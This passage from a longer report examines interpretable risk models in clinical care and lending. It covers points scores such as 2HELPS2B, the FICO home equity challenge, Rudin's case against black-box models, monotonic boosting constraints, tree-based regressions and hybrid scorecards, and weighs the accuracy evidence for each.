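The log-odds of a seizure are the points minus 3. The risk is 5% with no points, 12% with one, 27% with two and 50% with three. A doctor can memorise the table and see at once that an earlier seizure raises the risk of a patient with one point from 12% to 27%. A study that tested the score on new patients in 2020 proposed one hour of recording for people with no points, 12 hours for one point and at least 24 hours for two or more.

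2HELPS2B is still a logistic regression, with coefficients restricted to whole numbers, so it meets any readability requirement that an ordinary points table meets. Researchers have since proposed faster ways to build such tables, including AutoScore in 2020 and FasterRisk in 2022. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023) continues this work for intensive care patients.

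### Why clinics have been slower than researchers

Additive models with learned curves have had a less obvious route into clinics. In 2022 Wang and colleagues reported that a large hospital planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for its own use, but this does not show that patients benefited. *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023) used explainable boosting machines mainly to study what makes childbirth dangerous. Research on the method continues, and *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) proposes improvements to the algorithm.

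Demands for transparency are a poor explanation for the slow adoption of additive models. A doctor can inspect an additive model about as easily as a regression with many interactions, and it should be no harder for the additive model to meet the FDA's condition that doctors be able to review the basis of a recommendation.

Small gains are a more likely reason, since a single clinic would hardly notice the 1.4-point improvement on pneumonia. The Pneumonia Severity Index had also been available for much longer and had evidence from practice. Cooper and colleagues (2005) cite a controlled trial with 1,743 patients in which doctors who received a mortality model's predictions used fewer hospital resources without harming patients. The developers of a new additive model would have to pay for a similar trial to show that the model improves on the index.

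The curves are also harder to move from one hospital to another. A journal can print PREVENT's 20 coefficients in a small table, but the pneumonia model has 56 curves and surfaces, some with dozens of steps. Some steps reflect local habits, such as entering a normal heart rate as zero. In another database studied by Chang and colleagues, someone had filled in missing values of an oxygen measurement with the average, 332. Doctors had mostly skipped the test in healthier patients, so predicted risk dropped sharply at exactly 332. At a hospital that handled missing values differently, the model would underestimate the risk for any patient whose measured value was 332.

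A hospital can find such problems only if a doctor and a data specialist go through the curves together, and it may have to repeat the work whenever it retrains the model. In Wang and colleagues' study, a physician and several researchers edited the sepsis model on a video call. A small hospital may not have staff who can do this.

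## The FICO home equity challenge and constrained models in lending

A lender can spread the cost of a new model over far more decisions than a clinic can, so a readable model that predicts slightly better should appeal more to lenders than to clinics. In 2018 the credit score company FICO held a public contest that tested how accurate such a model could be. Google and academics at five universities helped to run it, according to insideARM, a trade publication for debt collectors.

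Contestants received about 10,000 anonymised applications for home equity lines of credit, which let homeowners borrow against the value of their homes. Each record had 23 inputs from credit bureau files. Contestants had to predict whether the borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments in the first two years. About half did, a far higher rate than a lender would normally accept.

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, describes the challenge in *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a statement for the United States Senate. She recalls that the organisers told entrants to build a black box, a model that people cannot follow, and then explain it. She says they did not think an accurate interpretable model was possible. FICO described the task more broadly, as building models that were both highly accurate and explainable. Rudin and her colleagues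 submitted a model that needed no separate explanation.

### Eleven small regressions

The team first described its entry in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018). A fuller account by Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, calls it a two-layer additive risk model. The researchers sorted the 23 inputs into ten groups, such as missed payments and length of credit history. Each group has its own logistic regression, which estimates the probability of default from that group alone. An eleventh regression combines the ten probabilities, r₁ to r₁₀:

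log-odds of default = b + a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + … + a₁₀r₁₀

None of the weights a₁ to a₁₀ may be negative, so a higher risk in one group can never lower the total.

Within each group, the points for most inputs change in steps. One input is an "external risk estimate", which is higher for safer applicants. Everyone with a known estimate starts at −1.094 points. An estimate below 81 adds 0.768 points, one below 76 adds a further 0.595, one below 71 a further 0.748, and one below 64 a further 0.782. An applicant with an estimate of 33 gets all four additions, for a total of 1.799 points, while an applicant with 73 gets only the first two, for a total of 0.269. The training procedure doesn't allow negative steps, so a lower estimate can never reduce the points.

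Unlike an ordinary scorecard, the model converts each of its ten group sums into a probability before weighting it. If a group has a weight of 2, raising its sum from 0 to 1 raises its probability from 50% to 73% and adds 0.46 to the final log-odds. Raising the sum from 3 to 4 raises the probability only from 95% to 98% and adds 0.06. Further signs of the same problem therefore add little to the final log-odds once a group's probability is already high.

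Chen and colleagues compared the model with others on ten different test sets. They ran the other methods twice, with the original inputs and with inputs cut into bins:

| Model | Average AUC, original inputs | Average AUC, binned inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.771 | 0.801 |
| Gradient boosting (XGBoost) | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Random forest | 0.744 | 0.757 |
| Neural network with two layers | 0.750 | 0.800 |
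| Monotonic scorecard with one layer | – | 0.805 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | – | 0.806 |

Binning mattered much more than the choice of model. It raised regression's AUC by three points, whereas the second layer added only 0.1 points to the one-layer version, which is a scorecard with monotonic constraints. Some of the gain from binning probably comes from missing values, which FICO recorded as −7, −8 or −9. A regression on the original inputs treats these codes as very low numbers, while the binned version gives each code its own points. The results therefore support careful scorecards at least as much as they support the new model.

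The results also come from a small dataset, on which flexible methods have little chance to show an advantage. The external risk estimate already combines several measures of risk. A reader can see how many points an applicant loses because of it, but not how the bureau calculated it.

### What the judges rewarded

IBM won first prize with a method that learns short logical rules, so the winning model was readable too. FICO's judges scored entries on how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who knew the subject but did not see the model's prediction, and on how long that person needed to review them. When Chen and colleagues ran IBM's method on the same data, it classified 71.1% of applicants correctly, against 73.8% for their own model. The IBM method's AUC was only 0.62, probably because a yes-or-no rule cannot rank the people within each group. FICO's experts evaluated the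 Duke entry and gave it a separate prize, the FICO Recognition Award.

These judgements reflect what data scientists and credit experts find useful, and a refused applicant may need something else. For one demonstration applicant with a predicted risk of 95.2%, the Duke software picks the two groups that add most to the risk, then the two largest factors in each. It lists the worst delinquency on the public record in the past year, a share of 95% or less of accounts that were never delinquent, an average account age of 48 months or less, and an average age of 69 months or less. Any average of 48 months or less is also below 69, so a lender would have only three distinct reasons to put in an adverse action notice.

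The software also measures each group's contribution from zero, in effect comparing the applicant with an imaginary person who has no risk. A lender with this model would still have to choose one of the comparison groups in the commentary to Regulation B.

### Rudin's argument and the replies to it

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that lenders, courts and hospitals should use interpretable models instead of explaining complex ones. She also counts any secret model as a black box. By that definition, the first Epic sepsis model was a black box even though it was a regression.

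She first argues that complex models are often no more accurate than simple ones on tables of meaningful inputs, once analysts have prepared the data well. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, while reading the results helped the team find errors in the data and improve the predictions much more. In her Senate statement, she goes further and describes interpretable models as equally accurate for tabular data in general.

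The evidence on accuracy described earlier supports the cautious version of the claim better than the general one, because flexible models did better on most credit datasets. In medical AI, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard note that several authors expect interpretability to reduce accuracy.

Rudin next argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model in every case would be the model. If the explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a person cannot know whether their case is among the other 10%. The explanation may even rely on different inputs from the model. For example, a model might predict arrests from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race. A second model could imitate its predictions by using race, and people would wrongly conclude that the first model used race too.

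This is a strong objection to explanations that imitate a model, but lenders can use other kinds. Shapley values for an applicant add up exactly to the gap between that applicant's score and the comparison score. A lender can check a statement such as "with $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified" by running the model again. Both kinds of explanation can be accurate, although they leave out most of what the model does.

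Rudin also objects to that incompleteness. Chen and colleagues describe a consumer whom a credit bureau praises for low card use but also warns about having too few accounts, which leaves the person unsure whether to borrow more. However, a scorecard could produce both messages, since one factor can add points while another subtracts them. A published points table would show the consumer the size of each effect, which the messages leave out.

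Another premise concerns facts outside the data. A judge who uses COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, may not know that it ignores how serious the current crime is. If the formula were public, the judge could see this. A loan officer faces a similar problem when an applicant has just been promised a better job. The officer could see from a complete list of inputs that the model had not counted the promise, even if nobody could read the model itself. But neither the list nor a readable formula would show how much the promise should change the decision.

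Rudin also warns that complicated procedures lead to mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and if staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of people will have at least one error in their record. This is an argument against using many inputs, especially those typed by hand. A boosted model with ten inputs is no more prone to typing errors than a scorecard with the same ten.

Based on these premises, Rudin suggests a possible rule that would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate their interpretable alternatives were. In her Senate statement, she proposed applying the stronger rule to home loans. She told AIhub in an interview that black boxes are acceptable where errors matter little, as in advertising, or where a person can check the output afterwards.

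The effect of the stronger rule depends on how equal performance is defined. On FICO's home equity data, it would exclude boosted trees under almost any definition. A bank whose boosted model gained two points on millions of applicants could keep the model unless a regulator considered two points negligible. None of the lending laws described earlier contains such a rule, although the European Central Bank's guide to capital models comes close.

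### Boosted trees that can move in only one direction

For lenders, the simplest compromise between a scorecard and an unrestricted boosted model is gradient boosting with monotonic constraints. An analyst specifies whether increasing each input may only raise predicted risk, only lower it, or do either. If higher card utilisation may only raise risk, the algorithm rejects a split at, say, 50% utilisation when the group with higher utilisation would get a lower predicted risk. It also limits the values that later splits may produce on each side. Every tree therefore satisfies the constraint, and so does the full model, because it adds the trees together.

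Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how monotonicity constraints affected the predictive performance of three popular boosting programs on five public datasets. The table gives the average change after adding the constraints. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for default, 0 otherwise), so an increase means worse predictions.

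| Dataset | Training cases | Constrained inputs | Loss of AUC | Increase in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| LendingClub | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |

These are percentages of the original value, so a 1% loss from an AUC of 0.78 is about 0.8 points. The constraints barely reduced AUC on the two largest datasets. Koklev suggests that they reduce it most when an analyst constrains many inputs and has only a moderate number of cases, as with the Polish companies. Five datasets are too few to confirm this, and company accounts may differ from consumer records in other ways.

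Constraining an input in the wrong direction lowers AUC much more than constraining it in the right one. When Koklev reversed the directions in one of the programs, the average loss of AUC rose from 0.9% to 8.6%, and it reached 21.2% on the Give Me Some Credit dataset. Koklev recommends leaving inputs such as age unconstrained, because risk may be high for both the youngest and the oldest borrowers.

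The benchmark compares boosted models only with each other, so it does not show whether a constrained one still beats regression. A separate study, *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, reports an AUC of 0.775 for XGBoost and 0.719 for a scorecard on the Taiwanese data, a gap of 5.6 points. Koklev's constraints lowered XGBoost's AUC on that dataset by 0.8%, or about 0.6 points, which would leave a gap of roughly five points. This is only a rough estimate because the two studies prepared the data differently.

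Regulation B contains no general requirement that lending models use monotonic constraints. Poretschkin and Naeven describe these constraints as good practice, which fits the American rules better than Chen and colleagues' description of them as a legal requirement.

### What the constraint promises an applicant

The two-tree model used earlier refuses anyone whose total exceeds 0.5. Suppose a third tree finds that, in a small sample, people with more than 90% card utilisation defaulted slightly less often, and subtracts 0.2 for them. The totals for an applicant with a recent missed payment are then:

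| Card utilisation | Total without constraint | Total with constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 95% | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Without the constraint, an applicant who paid a card down from 95% to 60% utilisation would look riskier. The constraint makes the algorithm reject the third tree, and paying down the card can never raise the applicant's predicted risk as long as nothing else in the file changes. It also means that a lender who approves someone with 45% utilisation must approve anyone with lower utilisation and an otherwise identical record.

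The applicant still does not know how far to pay the card down. Reducing utilisation from 95% to 60% has no effect, while reducing it to 50% brings the total to 0.4 and leads to approval. The applicant also cannot tell from the constraint that high utilisation worsens the total by 1.3 after a recent missed payment but by only 0.3 without one, or which of the two facts was the main reason for refusal. The guarantee does not hold if the applicant pays off the card with a new loan, because the loan changes other inputs.

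### A regression that borrows splits from trees

Penalised logistic tree regression, which Dumitrescu and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes such combinations visible. It first grows very small trees to find useful thresholds. A tree with one split turns an input into a yes-or-no question, such as whether utilisation exceeds 50%. A tree with two splits produces a question about two inputs, such as whether a person has both high utilisation and a recent missed payment. The answers then enter a logistic regression alongside the original inputs, and a penalty removes most of the terms that add little.

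The original two-tree model fits this form exactly:

total = 0.4 × (recent missed payment) + 0.3 × (utilisation above 50%) + 1.0 × (both)

Each bracket is 1 if its statement is true and 0 if false. A loan officer can read the extra risk from having both problems directly from the last term. But the number of candidate terms grows quickly, from 65 with ten inputs to 3,915 with 87, so the model's readability depends on how many terms the penalty removes.

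In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) tested this method and explainable boosting machines, the additive models described in the previous section, on LendingClub loans. With the initial 87 inputs, an ordinary regression had an AUC of 0.665, XGBoost 0.669 and the explainable boosting machine 0.674. They then ranked the inputs using Shapley values from the XGBoost model and found that keeping more than about ten brought no substantial improvement. They used the complex model to design the readable one, and a lender would not need the complex model to score applicants.

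With the shorter lists, the explainable boosting machine did at least as well as XGBoost, while penalised logistic tree regression did worse than both. Even with all 87 inputs, the gain over plain regression was under one point, which may not justify the extra work for a small lender. The researchers also gave defaults extra weight during training. This usually makes the predicted probabilities of default too high, so a bank would have to recalibrate them before using them to set prices or capital.

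In their additive model, the surface for income and loan size added risk for people with high incomes and small loans, although the separate curves for income and loan size both looked sensible. Schwartz and colleagues regard this as contrary to financial logic, but such a surface only corrects the two curves. If high income lowers the log-odds by 0.4, a small loan lowers them by 0.3 and the surface adds back 0.1, the applicant's log-odds still fall by 0.6. A loan officer who looked at the surface alone could easily misread it. Adding nine surfaces improved the best of their accuracy measures by only 0.4%, so a lender could reasonably leave them out.

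### A scorecard with a correction

A lender can also keep its scorecard and train a boosted model to predict the scorecard's errors. The final probability is the scorecard's estimate plus a share of the predicted error. In the study of thin-file borrowers, who have little credit history, such a hybrid reached an AUC of 0.776 on the Taiwanese data, about the same as XGBoost alone.

The researchers measured how much of each prediction came from the scorecard by dividing the scorecard's probability by the sum of that probability and the size of the correction. They call a prediction fully interpretable if this ratio is at least 0.9, and driven by machine learning if it is below 0.7. Only 6.3% of the Taiwanese cases were fully interpretable, and 65.1% were driven by machine learning. A lender that advertised this hybrid as a scorecard would mislead most of its customers about how it had scored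 them.

However, the ratio partly reflects how risky a person is. If the scorecard estimates a 60% risk and the correction is five percentage points, the ratio is 60/65, or 0.92. If the scorecard estimates a 10% risk and the correction is the same, the ratio is 10/15, or 0.67, and the prediction counts as opaque. The researchers acknowledge this link.

It also complicates their findings on fairness. They applied the hybrid to survey data from four East African countries to predict whether people had a bank account, not whether they would default. Rural people were 18 percentage points more likely than urban people to fall into the opaque group, and people with at most primary education were 32 points more likely than those with more schooling. People with a low predicted chance of having an account tend to get a low ratio, so these gaps may partly come from the measure itself. In lending,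 some groups might receive less reliable reasons for refusal. A lender could check this by directly comparing the size of the corrections across groups.

The survey data also show that it is easy to credit the wrong part of a hybrid model for its gains. The hybrid's Brier score was 0.085, against 0.158 for the original regression, but recalibration alone lowered the regression's score to 0.088. The boosted correction mostly improved the ranking, raising the AUC from 0.854 to 0.869.

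### Who uses such models

Several companies have built flexible but constrained models for lending. Chen and colleagues name NeuroDecision, from the credit bureau Equifax, and a type of additive model that the bank Wells Fargo described. They doubt that a lender could use the Wells Fargo model as published, because it did not seem to include monotonic constraints. Both models were proprietary, so applicants could not inspect them, even if the companies' analysts could.

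Rudin thinks the market encourages this secrecy. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its income if customers could copy a short formula. She suggests paying developers a lump sum for models that they then release to the public.

FICO prefers to use machine learning to help experts build scorecards faster. It warned that models without expert constraints could cause "market confusion" and systemic risk if they spread through the lending market. FICO earns money from the established score, so it has an interest in that conclusion. It also sells machine-learning tools, and its *A top 5 US bank leverages machine learning* describes an unnamed bank with about 70 million customers that wanted to move beyond traditional scorecards for cards, mortgages and other loans. This is a supplier's account of its own customer, so it is weak evidence of how well the models perform.

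VantageScore, Upstart and SCHUFA, described earlier, show that machine learning already affects real lending decisions in different ways. Schwartz and colleagues cite a November 2024 European Banking Authority report that found 54% of European banks used AI for credit scoring or assessing creditworthiness. That figure does not distinguish constrained models from unrestricted ones, or models that decide most loans from those that support a few decisions.

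### Obstacles that remain once people can read the model

A bank must still take a readable model through the validation and approval steps described earlier, although monotonic constraints leave the validator fewer odd jumps to look for. Managers can also be hard to persuade. insideARM notes that tools for explaining machine learning do not guarantee approval inside a company, and presents readable models as a possible solution.

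Software has become a smaller obstacle. In 2018 Rudin complained that standard toolkits offered little support for interpretable models, but the three boosting programs that Koklev tested all include monotonic constraints. Skilled staff are harder to find. Rudin observes that many organisations have no analysts trained to build interpretable models, and that machine-learning courses seldom teach the newer methods. An analyst can enter a constraint in seconds but needs to understand borrowers to choose its direction, and Koklev's reversed constraints show how damaging a wrong choice can be.

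Old and new scores also have to be comparable, because lenders base approval thresholds, interest rates and credit limits on the old ones. A lender can convert any model's probabilities to its existing scale, so that 600 still means odds of 30 to 1, but individual customers' scores will change. The applicant with 580 points had an estimated default risk of 6.3%. If a new model estimates the risk at 9%, the score falls to 569 although nothing in the applicant's file has changed. If the lender cuts an existing customer's credit limit after such a fall, its notice can list only factors that the new model scored, so the customer may never learn that the lender changed its model.
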